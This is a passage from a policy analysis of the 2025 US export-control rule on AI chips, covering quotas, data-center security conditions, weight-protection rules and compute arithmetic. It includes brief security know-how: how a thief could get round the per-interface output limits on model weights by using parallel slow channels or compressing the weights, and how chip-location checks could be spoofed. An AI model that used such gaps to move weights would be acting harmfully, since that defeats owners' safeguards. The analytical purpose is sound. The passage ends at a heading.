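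This works well for ruling out China but less well for proving that a chip is in a particular country. Johor is so close to Singapore that the delays would be much the same in both places. A ping also shows only that some machine answered. A dishonest operator could send a server to Shenzhen and leave an ordinary computer in Johor to reply in its place. To prevent that, each chip would have to sign its replies with a secret key that nobody could copy.

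BIS did not require such a feature. It asked only for an "overview" of the applicant's ability to verify location, and set no accuracy standard or schedule for checks. Inspections and the half-yearly chip counts would probably have done more to deter smuggling.

G42, the Abu Dhabi AI company, later volunteered for stricter controls. Jacob Helberg, the US undersecretary of state for economic affairs, told a House committee in February 2026 that G42's plan included "cryptographic tracking and end-user verifications", according to *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work in field of AI* (Combs, 2026). Helberg described the plan as a pilot for a voluntary model that other large companies might follow.

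### The quarterly quotas

BIS wrote the quotas in TPP, but every figure is a round number of chips at 15,825 TPP each.

| Quarter | Quota per company and country (TPP) | Chips at 15,825 TPP each |
|---|---|---|
| 2025, first | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| 2025, second | 949,500,000 | 60,000 |
| 2025, third | 1,266,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 2025, fourth | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| 2026, first | 1,899,000,000 | 120,000 |
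| 2026, second | 2,690,250,000 | 170,000 |
| 2026, third | 3,481,500,000 | 220,000 |
| 2026, fourth | 4,272,750,000 | 270,000 |
| 2027, all four | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The H100's TPP is about 15,832, so officials almost certainly wrote the schedule in H100s and then converted it to TPP. The quota grew by 20,000 chips a quarter until early 2026 and by 50,000 a quarter after that, then stayed level throughout 2027.

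Each quarter's figure caps the total a company could have had installed in the country, including chips installed under earlier quotas. A company with 40,000 H100s in March 2025 could have added 20,000 in the second quarter. A company approved by BIS in late 2026 could have installed 270,000 at once. Chips that failed or were resold would no longer have counted toward the cap, so a company at its limit could have replaced old chips with newer ones of the same total TPP.

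In the first quarter of 2025, the quota for a national validated end user was smaller than the country cap of about 49,900 H100s, so an unvetted buyer could in principle have licensed more chips than a validated one. This would have ended in April 2025, before companies had to comply with the rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security based the quotas on an analysis of the clusters developers needed to train the largest models and how fast those clusters were likely to grow. It set the quotas "approximately 12 months, or one generation, behind" the size it expected the most advanced models to require.

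BIS did not publish the analysis, but moving each figure back by a year gives a rough idea of its forecast. The quota for the first quarter of 2026 was 120,000, so BIS presumably believed that training the most advanced models took about 120,000 H100-equivalents in early 2025. The same method suggests it expected the requirement to reach 320,000 in early 2026. The flat quota for 2027 would then imply that BIS expected the largest clusters to stop growing during 2026, which is hard to believe. More likely, it did not trust a forecast that far ahead and chose a cautious figure.

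BIS barred validated companies from training controlled models outside Tier 1 without permission. If every company had complied, a larger cluster in Abu Dhabi would not have produced a more advanced controlled model. Sizing the quotas by training clusters still makes sense as a safeguard, because if a company broke the condition, or its government seized the data center, the cluster would be a generation behind the best. The rule did not require a buyer with an ordinary license to promise anything about training, although BIS could have attached such a condition to the license.

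### Three approved companies in one country

BIS allowed several national validated end users in the same country and set no maximum number.

Suppose BIS had approved three companies in the Emirates and each had filled its quota in 2027:

3 × 320,000 = 960,000 H100-equivalents

That is about 15.2 billion TPP, or 19 times the country cap of 790 million. If other buyers had also used the whole country cap, the total would have passed one million H100-equivalents, with licensed chips making up about 5 percent. American cloud companies with universal status and buyers using the small-order exception could have added more.

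The country cap was therefore a poor guide to how much computing power a country could have. In a country with strong applicants, the total would have depended mainly on how many of them officials approved. The cap would have constrained local firms if they could not afford the security measures or did not want to open their records to the US government.

The stacking also weakens BIS's reasoning about the frontier. A quota of 320,000 might keep one company a year behind, but three companies with neighboring data centers could together have held three times that and rented it all to one customer, as long as the customer did not use it to train controlled models.

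BIS did not specify whether related companies would share a national quota. For small orders, the regulation adds up purchases under the ultimate parent, but the table of national quotas refers only to each "company". An Indian conglomerate could have sought approval for two subsidiaries, for a combined 640,000 H100-equivalents in 2027. Officials could have refused the second application, though the quota provision did not require them to. One company could also have obtained authorizations in several countries. With full quotas in India, Brazil, Kenya and Poland, it would have had 1.28 million.

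### Whether a government agreement was required

Two passages in the regulation's binding text conflict on whether national status depended on an agreement between governments. Under § 748.15, which covers applications, assurances from the government of the country where the data center would operate "may be sought" before approval, which leaves the decision to officials. But paragraph 12 of the guidelines in Supplement No. 10 makes Tier 2 companies eligible only if an arrangement exists "between their government and the United States".

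Section 748.15 and paragraph 12 also seem to refer to different governments. If an Indian company wanted a data center in Kenya, § 748.15 seems to mean assurances from Kenya's government, while "their government" in paragraph 12 more naturally means India's.

Paragraph 12 and § 748.15 are best read together as setting a minimum for Tier 2 companies and allowing officials to ask the host country for more. On this reading, a French company could have qualified for a data center in Mumbai without any arrangement between India and the United States, unless officials chose to ask India for assurances. An Indian company would have needed such an arrangement to qualify for a data center there.

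The October 2024 data-center program had also called for assurances from host governments, but only in countries where AI chips already needed licenses (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). The 2025 rule would have made such agreements important to companies in about 150 countries, and the State and Commerce Departments could hardly have negotiated with all those governments quickly.

A strict requirement for government assurances would also have undermined one purpose of the country caps, to push large buyers toward validated status. A Kenyan company could have hired guards, vetted its staff and secured its network, and still been ineligible because its government had no arrangement with the United States. Governments that gave assurances could also have had their national quotas raised, but BIS did not specify whether one agreement would cover both the higher quota and companies' eligibility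 for validated status.

An approved company would still have depended on diplomacy, because BIS could revoke its status if either government withdrew from the arrangement. The regulation does not specify what would then happen to the chips already in the company's data center.

### G42 and the other likely applicants

G42 was the most obvious candidate. It wanted far more chips than the Emirates' national quota allowed, and its suppliers already needed licenses. According to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*, G42 had obtained licenses for Nvidia chips during the Biden administration under security measures it had designed to exceed the license conditions. Large data-center companies in India and Malaysia might have followed, but they had less reason to apply early because they could still buy chips without a license until May 2025.

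On January 29, 2025, the export-filing notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76* (2025) introduced a code, C77, for exports to national validated end users. The filing system was therefore ready for shipments to these approved companies, but the notice doesn't show whether anyone used the code.

No company is publicly known to have received national status, though an early approval remains possible, as it does for universal status. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the guidelines were still in the regulations in late August 2026, more than a year after BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

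G42 got its chips by other means. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the export of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi AI company, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). If these were all GB300s, at about 60,000 TPP each by the CSIS conversion, each company's approval covered about 2.1 billion TPP, or 133,000 H100-equivalents. That is more than a national validated end user could have installed in that quarter, though G42 would not have received all the chips at once.

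The approval also supported a one-gigawatt cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle and other partners, according to AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*. Under the 2025 rule's provisions on shared sites, both G42 and Oracle would have needed national authorizations if G42 owned the chips and Oracle ran the servers.

In July 2026, BIS exempted two Emirati companies, G42 and its subsidiary Core42, from chip licensing on condition that they become American. G42 presented this as an approval under the AI framework between the US and UAE governments, so an intergovernmental agreement mattered here too. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* gives the approval's expiry date as April 6, 2027, while Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives a deadline of April 10.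 As a national validated end user, G42 would have been limited to 220,000 H100-equivalents in July 2026, but it could have remained Emirati.

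## Security conditions for authorized data centers

Companies with universal or national validated end user status had to follow Supplement No. 10 to Part 748 of the EAR, which has nineteen paragraphs covering their owners, equipment, buildings, staff and customers. Buyers with ordinary licenses had to meet similar terms only if BIS wrote them into the license.

Such a list was new for AI data centers. New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that policymakers had mostly treated them like other data centers, with no cybersecurity requirements of their own. The United States still had no single comprehensive framework for data centers in June 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026).

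The table sorts the paragraphs by the threat they address.

| Threat or purpose | Paragraphs | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign influence | 2, 3, 13 | No ties to certain military users, no Chinese AI chips, disclosure of owners |
| Theft and diversion of chips | 4, 10, 16, 17 | Secure shipping and disposal, half-yearly counts |
| Theft of model weights | 8, 14, 15 | FedRAMP High, dedicated storage, limits on output rate |
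| Insiders | 18 | Vetting of anyone with unescorted access |
| Misuse | 7, 9 | Limits on training, human rights terms |
| Too much computing power abroad | 5, 6 | Notice of moves and percentage limits, for universal status only |
| Eligibility and enforcement | 1, 11, 12, 19 | Track record, monitoring, penalties |

### Foreign influence and Chinese equipment

Paragraph 2 required a company, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no ties, including joint research, with any "military end user" or "military-intelligence end user". The paragraph names no countries, and it uses a definition from elsewhere in the EAR that covers armed services in general. A literal reading would have excluded an American cloud company that works for the US Army. BIS surely meant the armed forces of China and other countries of concern.

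Paragraph 3 required every validated company to comply, as if it were American, with a US Treasury rule that restricts American investment in Chinese companies working on advanced chips, quantum computing or AI. An Indian data-center company, for example, might have had to pass up an investment in a Chinese AI startup even if Indian law allowed it.

The company also had to show that it had "eliminated supply chain dependencies" on AI chips above the 3A090.a thresholds, and on certain advanced network equipment, if the maker was headquartered in a Tier 3 country. The Federal Communications Commission keeps a list of security threats that includes Huawei equipment, and the same requirement applied to products on that list. A company in Riyadh could therefore hardly have run Huawei's AI chips alongside Nvidia's.

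It is less clear how far down the supply chain this went. In the application, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked only for a plan to "limit" such equipment from entering the data center and its supply chain, a lower standard than eliminating it. Paragraph 3 also doesn't specify whether a data center counts as dependent on Chinese equipment if the networks that carry its traffic are. This question applies to Saudi Arabia, where Huawei is the main supplier of 5G equipment, as Egan (2025) notes in *Global Compute and National Security*.

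The disclosure terms were too strict to be workable. Companies had to report any stake or loan held by an entity headquartered in Tier 3 or by anyone on two US blacklists. A company whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a Tier 1 country could leave out investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower, but a company listed in Mumbai had no such exemption. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower figure was $1 million, so a cloud company worth $2 trillion would have had to report a Chinese fund holding 0.00005 percent of its shares. Listed companies seldom know their shareholders in that much detail.

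Under paragraph 13, officials would decide whether a reported stake was acceptable, using the tests of foreign ownership, control or influence that the US government applies to contractors with access to classified information. They would also look at the company's finances, its record on technology transfer and any counterintelligence concerns about its managers.

### Theft and diversion of chips

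An Indian company with national status that bought 10,000 H100s would have had to agree on a shipment security plan with the chip supplier, use vetted shippers, record who held the chips at each stage and inspect them on arrival. It would have had to report any theft, loss or tampering to BIS within 30 days.

Once the chips were installed, the company needed hardware and software to "detect and defeat tampering", and procedures to prevent anyone from seizing them. BIS didn't specify who might seize them, but the host government is the obvious candidate. A company can't do much to stop a government from taking chips by force, so the procedures would probably have consisted of wiping data and disabling machines. When the chips wore out, the company had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify and that did not put another user over its cap.

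Paragraph 10 called for a "complete facility-specific chip accounting" every February 1 and August 1. Its clause on installed chips left out Tier 3 and also "countries not listed" in Tier 1. Taken literally, this meant a company had to count the chips in each of its data centers in Germany (Tier 1) but not in India (Tier 2). The word "not" is almost certainly a drafting error, since BIS worried least about Tier 1 countries. A second clause, which asked for a breakdown of the company's total computing power, covered both tiers.

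### FedRAMP High

The US government uses FedRAMP to vet cloud services before federal agencies use them. Its High level is for the most sensitive unclassified data, such as law enforcement or health records whose loss could do severe harm. A provider at that level must meet roughly 400 requirements, or "controls", from NIST 800-53, a catalog published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology. These include login rules, activity logs, backups and locked doors.

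Paragraph 14 required data centers to meet security requirements consistent with FedRAMP High. BIS added nine controls from the catalog FedRAMP uses, including round-the-clock guards and tests in which hired experts try to get into the building. It did not require FedRAMP certification, which was sensible because FedRAMP exists for companies that sell to US agencies, and a data center in Johor may have no such customers.

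BIS set some requirements for the building itself:

- no windows in the areas that hold the servers;
- a roving guard patrol around the clock, or sensors on the perimeter with a 15-minute response time;
- compliance with three sections of a Defense Department construction standard.

FedRAMP (2026) launched new rules on June 24, 2026, that renamed the High level "Class D" and third-party assessors "independent assessors", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). The copy of Supplement No. 10 that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still used the old terms.

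### How fast model weights could leave

Under paragraph 8, controlled model weights could go to a facility in a Tier 2 country only if a company from an allied country owned or operated it. This applied even to companies that met every security condition. For example, an Indian company with national status could not have stored the weights at a Mumbai site that it both owned and ran, but the site could have held them if Microsoft had run it.

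Paragraph 15 required a company that held model weights to keep them on dedicated devices that no other organization used. The company also had to review every interface through which someone could reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and limit each interface's output to the rate needed for its legitimate purpose. Stricter terms applied if someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months.

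The calculation is simple:

time to copy the weights = size of the weights ÷ output rate

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so the dividing line for this model is about 127 kilobytes per second. The table applies the formula to three made-up interfaces.

| Interface | Maximum output | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
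|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 10-gigabit network link | 1.25 gigabytes per second | 27 minutes |
| Chat service with 10,000 users at once, each receiving 200 bytes per second | 2 megabytes per second | 12 days |
| Internal monitoring tool | 10 kilobytes per second | 6.3 years |

BIS did not ban the chat service, although it is far above the speed threshold. An interface that fast had to be a "narrow, well-defined API", which accepts only certain kinds of request, such as a question to the model. The company also had to secure the interface against attempts to reconstruct the model. The network link would not have qualified because it can carry any file.

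Limiting connection speed is a good idea because model weights are very large and answers are small, so a connection can be fast enough to deliver answers yet nearly useless for stealing the weights. But the regulation applies the six-month test to each interface separately, so a thief could copy the weights through ten slow interfaces at once. It also doesn't specify whether to assume that the thief compresses the weights first. At 100 kilobytes per second, copying the full 2 terabytes takes about 231 days, which passes the test. If the thief first shrinks each parameter from 16 bits to 4, losing some quality, copying takes about 58 days, which fails.

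The think tank RAND had published a scale of five security levels for model weights in 2024. The first level is meant to stop amateurs, the third to stop criminal groups and insiders, and the fifth to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. BIS did not adopt the scale or specify which attackers a data center had to withstand. Its conditions overlap with much of RAND's advice, including fewer and more tightly controlled interfaces and an insider threat program, and they probably come closest to the third level. Although the rule is concerned mainly with hostile governments, it does not explicitly require confidential computing, which RAND also recommended and which keeps weights encrypted in memory while the chips use them.

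### Staff with access

The simplest way to steal weights or chips may be to get a job at the data center. Under paragraph 18, a company had to vet everyone with access and run a program to detect insider threats. It could not give unescorted access to people on US sanctions lists, or to anyone who had ever worked for a government, intelligence service or military in Tier 3 or for an organization on the Entity List, BIS's main blacklist. Former employees of other companies based in Tier 3 needed extra vetting.

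BIS based the exclusion on employment, not nationality, so a Chinese citizen who had worked only for Google would not have been excluded. It had no time limit and no exception for junior jobs, so it would have covered a Lebanese technician who once had a clerical post in a Beirut ministry, and any former Huawei engineer. A Russian who had done compulsory military service might also have been covered.

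This would have mattered most in the Gulf, where companies recruit heavily from abroad. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) cites an estimate that only about 15 percent of AI workers in the Emirates were educated there. Employers could have escorted excluded staff, but that would hardly have been practical for engineers working night shifts.

### Misuse by customers

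Besides the limits on training, BIS required companies to ensure that nobody used their chips to support military or intelligence bodies in Tier 3, or activities that enable repression. Paragraph 9 lists censorship, "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance" and abusive collection of genetic data. Applicants also needed a record of respecting human rights, or a credible plan for doing so.

A cloud company can check who its customers are but often can't see what they run, so it could not guarantee compliance with these terms. The terms would have been most awkward for a national company whose government was a customer. If police in the host country used its servers to monitor dissidents under a local law, the surveillance might be lawful but still arbitrary. BIS provided no test for such cases, so officials would have had to decide how hard to press a friendly government.

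The conditions did not bar data centers from serving ordinary Chinese companies. For example, a validated data center in Malaysia could have rented chips to a Chinese retailer to run an already trained AI model, as long as the retailer was not on a US blacklist and had no military connection.

### Deadlines, audits and penalties

BIS gave companies until January 15, 2026, to comply with paragraphs 14, 15 and 18, which cover the FedRAMP-level controls, the protections for model weights and the vetting of staff. The other paragraphs had no such delay. A company could therefore have filled a data center during 2025 (up to 100,000 H100-equivalents for a national validated end user) before it had to post guards or vet staff. Some delay was unavoidable because a year is a short time to reach FedRAMP High, but BIS could have reduced the risk by releasing only part of the quota until a site passed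 its first audit.

An accredited outside assessor had to certify each year that the company met the NIST controls, and the company had to make the result available to BIS. Only assessors that had already taken a cloud provider through FedRAMP High qualified. The required certification did not cover the output-rate limits, the removal of Chinese equipment or the human rights terms. For those, BIS relied on the company to monitor its own compliance, report any failure and keep records for five years.

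BIS could also inspect records and sites itself, but it had little money for this. Egan puts its annual enforcement budget at $57 million for all export controls. Inspecting a few dozen data centers on several continents would have been a considerable extra burden.

If a company broke the conditions, BIS could revoke its status and refuse it further chips or licenses, and other penalties under US law could apply. Losing the status would have been a serious threat to a company that was still expanding, but less so to one that had just finished building.

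None of the conditions applied when a company deliberately published its model weights, even though it could not store the same weights on a shared server.

### Cost and feasibility

BIS published no estimate of what the security conditions would cost. Its analysis covered only paperwork, which it estimated at 29.6 minutes per submission through its online licensing system, and left out guards, construction and audits. It also gave no figure for how many data centers outside the United States already met FedRAMP High.

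A week before the rule came out, Oracle's Ken Glueck wrote that the thousands of existing commercial data centers abroad, and most of those in the United States, "currently do not" meet the standard and have no reason to. He said the requirement would change the economics of building data centers around the world. Oracle knew the process from experience, but it also had a strong commercial interest in defeating the rule.

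Glueck's main point is plausible, because companies seek FedRAMP High to win US government work, and much of that work stays in the country. But he went too far in describing storage in the United States as part of FedRAMP High. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Proposed FAR Rule on Data Localization Would Undermine U.S. Cybersecurity Competitiveness* discusses a proposal to add such a requirement to government contracts for High-level cloud services, which would have been unnecessary if the standard already contained it. BIS borrowed the security controls and did not require companies abroad to store their data in the United States.

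Glueck also asked whether every existing data center would have to comply. The final text doesn't fully settle this, because paragraph 14 refers to "the VEU's datacenters" without limiting them to sites that receive chips under the authorization. Read literally, it would have required an American company that wanted to build in Kenya to upgrade its old data centers in Ohio as well. BIS more likely meant only the authorized sites, which would have made the cost far lower.

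For the largest cloud companies, the conditions were probably expensive but feasible. They already ran FedRAMP High services in the United States and could copy the procedures, and Microsoft asked the Trump administration to keep the security standards while attacking the caps. Local companies had a harder task. The White House said national validated end users would meet "the same security requirements", but an Indian company, for example, would have had to learn an American government standard from scratch and find one of the few qualified assessors. Meeting the requirements for windows and perimeter fences also costs much less in a new building than in one that already has tenants.

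### Which conditions reappeared in the Gulf

The Trump administration announced AI agreements with the Emirates and Saudi Arabia in May 2025, the same month it dropped the rule. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the Emirati agreement contained "strong security guarantees" against diversion. John Moolenaar, who chaired the House committee on China, called for "verifiable guardrails", according to The Cipher Brief. The terms were still not public in July 2025, when Egan suggested the abandoned rule's security requirements as a baseline. The agreements therefore cannot be compared with Supplement No. 10 paragraph by paragraph, but a few of the same ideas are visible.

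The clearest example is the removal of Chinese technology. G42 agreed to give up its Chinese partnerships and equipment before the US government approved chips for Microsoft's Emirati data center in December 2024. Egan adds that G42's Chinese investments reportedly went to another fund controlled by its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed. Paragraph 3 might not have prevented this transfer, because it covered a company's parents and subsidiaries but not a separate fund controlled by the same person. Officials could still have raised the transfer under paragraph 13. According to Egan, Saudi Arabia has made no comparable break with Chinese suppliers.

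Reporting duties also returned in November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and the Saudi company Humain with security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in detail. Just Security reports that export licenses for the Emirates had also limited remote access from China. If so, those licenses were stricter on this point than Supplement No. 10, which let validated companies rent chips to most Chinese businesses for running models.

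Those license conditions no longer apply to new shipments to G42, which has been exempt from chip licensing since July 2026. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become an American company, but Just Security found no sign that the Emirates had made new security commitments in return. In November 2026, BIS restored some control over remote access by requiring licenses for data centers that serve companies from embargoed countries. Saudi Arabia did not receive the July exemption, so BIS can still attach conditions to each of Humain's licenses.

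Supplement No. 10 barely addressed military attacks on data centers, a danger the war with Iran has exposed. Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in Bahrain and the Emirates in 2026. Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still down when Just Security published its analysis in July. Guards and windowless server rooms do not protect against missiles. The most relevant condition was a clause in paragraph 14 that required companies to assess how an adversary might damage their assets and how likely that was.

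## What the quotas amounted to in chips, electricity and training runs

BIS fixed each Tier 2 country's cap at 790 million TPP, so the number of chips it allowed fell as chips got faster. The cap would have covered about 49,900 H100s but only about 13,200 of Nvidia's B300s. By January 2026 the B300 brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A full quota of H100s would have needed about 70 megawatts to run and could have trained a model past the rule's threshold of 10^26 operations in two months. The cap was half the size of the world's largest AI data center in January 2025 and about a thirtieth the size of the largest by November 2026.

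### How many newer chips fit under the cap

To convert the cap, one divides 790 million by a chip's TPP. Nvidia rates the B200 at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so the calculation is:

4,500 × 8 = 36,000 TPP

790,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 21,900 chips

The table repeats this with the manufacturers' rounded figures. Rubin and the MI455X are Nvidia's and AMD's chips for 2026.

| Chip | Speed that sets its TPP (trillions per second) | TPP | Chips under the country cap | Chips under the yearly small-order limit |
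|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | 49,900 | 1,700 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 at 8 bits | 36,000 | 21,900 | 750 |
| Nvidia B300 | 15,000 at 4 bits | 60,000 | 13,200 | 450 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 35,000 at 4 bits | 140,000 | 5,600 | 190 |
| AMD MI455X | 20,000 at 8 bits | 160,000 | 4,900 | 170 |

Nvidia also advertises that Rubin can perform 50,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second when running trained models. If BIS had used that figure, the cap would have covered only 3,950 Rubin chips.

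A quota that allowed 49,900 H100s allowed only about 21,900 B200s, but this didn't hurt buyers, because that many B200s can do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic in fewer racks.

A country that filled its quota with B300s would have had about a third less 8-bit computing power than one that filled it with H100s. The B300's 8-bit speed, about 5,000 trillion operations per second, would give it a TPP of 40,000. But Nvidia made it three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, which raises its TPP to 60,000 because the EAR uses the highest score. 4-bit numbers work well for running finished models, but training has relied mainly on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

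This also complicates comparisons with real data centers. The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that works from satellite images, permits and company disclosures. Epoch also counts in H100-equivalents, but it compares chips by their 8-bit speed. In its data, which Globaia republishes, a CoreWeave data center in Norway with 20,096 B200s comes to about 50,800 H100-equivalents, and one in Melbourne with 18,400 B300s comes to about 46,500. Measured in TPP, however, the Melbourne site is larger. It has 1.1 billion TPP and would have exceeded a country cap by 40 percent, while the Norwegian site has about 720 million and would have fitted under one. (Norway and Australia were both in Tier 1, so neither had a cap.) Epoch counts a B300 as about 2.5 H100s, but under the rule it would have counted as 3.8, so Epoch's figures understate how much quota a building full of B300s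 would have used.

### Electricity

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and its share of the server and network roughly doubles that, to about 1.4 kilowatts:

49,900 × 1.4 kilowatts ≈ 70 megawatts

Real sites are close to this. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, a profile of a campus in the Malaysian state of Johor, puts its first 34,000 H100-equivalents at 50 megawatts, or just under 1.5 kilowatts each. Cooling takes additional power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that a whole facility needs 20 to 40 percent more power at peak than its computers do, which would bring a full quota of H100s to between 84 and 98 megawatts.

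Newer chips need less electricity for the same TPP. The Norwegian site uses about 2.1 kilowatts per B200 and the Melbourne site about 2.2 per B300. At those rates, a full quota of B200s would have needed about 46 megawatts, and a full quota of B300s about 29.

The cap's small size is clearest in megawatts, the unit developers and governments use to plan data centers. A single 100-megawatt data center filled with any of these three chips would have exceeded it, and one gigawatt of B300s equals about 34 country caps. But CSIS counted only four Tier 2 countries with more than a gigawatt of planned AI data centers.

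The quota for a national validated end user was more useful. Its 2027 level of 320,000 H100-equivalents would have allowed H100s drawing about 450 megawatts or B300s drawing about 185 megawatts.

### A training run on a full quota

At 16 bits, the usual precision for such estimates, an H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second at its peak. Suppose a developer gathered a country's whole quota in one cluster, ran it for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) and got 40 percent of the peak speed:

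49,900 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 operations

The cluster would have passed 10^26 operations, the rule's threshold for controlled model weights, after 59 days. A cluster with a quota's worth of B300s, each performing about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second, would have taken almost the full 90 days to reach the threshold. Training at 8 bits could have been up to twice as fast on either chip.

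The country cap therefore did not keep unvetted buyers below the rule's threshold. According to CSIS, the caps were meant to keep Tier 2 countries at least a generation behind a frontier of 10^26 operations. By that standard the cap was too high, at least in a country where one company could have bought most of the quota.

CSIS also understated the computing power of 50,000 H100s, calling it more than double what was used for GPT-4. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 A100s. At about 5,000 TPP each, those A100s total 125 million TPP, and the cap was more than six times that.

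On the same assumptions, a buyer with one year's small-order allowance of 1,700 H100s could have performed about 5 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, a twentieth of the threshold. This supports BIS's claim that such orders were far too small for training the most advanced models. A national validated end user with its full 2027 quota could have performed about 10^27 operations, though it had promised not to train controlled models outside Tier 1 without permission.

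By mid-2025, the most advanced developers had already exceeded the 1.5 × 10^26 training operations that a full country quota allowed. xAI's Grok 4, released that July, used around 5 × 10^26, more than three times as many, according to outside estimates. Developers publish few figures for their 2026 models, so the size of their data centers is a better guide. At the end of November 2026, the largest was xAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. In 90 days at 40 percent of peak, it could perform about 4.5 × 10^27 operations, 30 times the country quota's figure. That is a ceiling for one site, and actual runs may be smaller because owners often split a data center between several jobs.

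### How quickly the cap fell behind

The CSIS paper estimated that a cap of 50,000 H100s would shrink to 6,373 "2027 equivalents". Its starting point was 13,193 B300s. It then assumed that chip performance doubles every 1.9 years, which over two years means dividing by about 2.07:

2^(2 ÷ 1.9) ≈ 2.07

13,193 ÷ 2.07 ≈ 6,373

The arithmetic is right, since 6,373 chips would fill the cap if each had a TPP of about 124,000. The hardware forecast was also good, as Rubin passed that level a year early. But it doesn't follow that the smaller number of chips limits "the compute available" to Tier 2 countries, because the 6,373 chips would have had the same total TPP as the original 50,000, apart from the problem with 4-bit speeds.

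The cap became smaller relative to the clusters that leading developers were building. Gains in chip performance explain only part of this, because developers also bought more chips. Epoch AI finds that the size of the largest AI data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

| Date | Largest AI data center | H100-equivalents | Country cap as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 50% |
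| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 | 17% |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 | 11% |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 | 7% |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 3% |

By CSIS's count, the number of chips allowed under the cap falls by a factor of eight by 2027. Relative to the largest data center, the cap shrank by a factor of about fifteen in less than two years. If construction goes as Epoch expects, the largest data center in November 2027 will have the equivalent of about 3.5 million H100s, and the cap would have equaled 1.4 percent of that.

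The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in the rule that developers planned to build clusters "many times larger" than existing ones by the end of the decade. But it set no schedule for raising the country cap and left any change to its annual reviews.

### Were the company quotas a year behind?

The quotas for national validated end users rose over time, and BIS said it had set them about twelve months behind the size that the most advanced models would require. As a check on this, the table shows when the largest known data center in Epoch AI's records first reached the size of each new quota.

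| Start of quota | H100-equivalents | Largest data center reached this by | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 80,000 | August 2024 | 11 |
| October 2025 | 100,000 | September 2024 | 13 |
| January 2026 | 120,000 | February 2025 | 10 |
| April 2026 | 170,000 | February 2025 | 13 |
| July 2026 | 220,000 | June 2025 | 12 |
| October 2026 | 270,000 | June 2025 | 15 |
| January 2027 | 320,000 | October 2025 | 15 |

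This is a good forecast for such a fast-moving industry. The first two quotas, 40,000 and 60,000, are missing because the records begin at 80,000. The gap stayed between 10 and 13 months until autumn 2026, then began to widen. Because the quota was flat throughout 2027, it would have been more than two years behind by the end of that year.

The largest data center is only a rough guide to what the most advanced models require, since a developer may use part of one site or combine several. The comparison is also subject to the 4-bit problem. A company that filled its October 2026 quota with B300s could have installed about 71,000 of them, which Epoch's method would count as only 180,000 H100-equivalents. The largest data center had passed that size in February 2025, so the company would have been more than 19 months behind.

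CSIS overstated how generous these quotas were. It wrote that the late-2025 quota of 100,000 H100s was three times the capacity of xAI's Colossus, the largest American cluster of 2024. But Epoch counted 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus in September 2024, so the quota only matched its capacity.

### What countries announced, licensed and installed

Announcements are weak evidence of whether a cap would have restricted anyone, because developers cancel or shrink many projects. Licenses show what a buyer was allowed to import, and installed chips are the best evidence of demand. The table lists the three separately, and its installed figures are Epoch's estimates, except for India's.

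| Country | Announced | Licensed | Installed by late 2026 | Demand above the country cap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 5-gigawatt campus, starting with 1 gigawatt for OpenAI | Equivalent of 35,000 B300s for G42; approved buyers exempt since July 2026 | None confirmed at the OpenAI site | Yes |
| Saudi Arabia | About 600,000 Nvidia chips | Equivalent of 35,000 B300s for Humain | Unclear | Yes |
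| Malaysia | About 3.5 gigawatts by 2027 | No general license requirement until November 2026 | 584,000 H100-equivalents at one campus | Yes |
| India | More than 8 gigawatts of data centers of all kinds | No general license requirement | No national count; the largest AI site had 5.8 megawatts in June 2025 | Possibly |
| Singapore | 300 megawatts more for data centers of all kinds | No general license requirement until November 2026 | No national count | Possibly |

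All these projects went ahead without the caps. If BIS had enforced the rule, some owners would probably have built in Tier 1 instead, so the figures measure how much demand would have been subject to the caps, not how much would have been built under them.

### The Gulf

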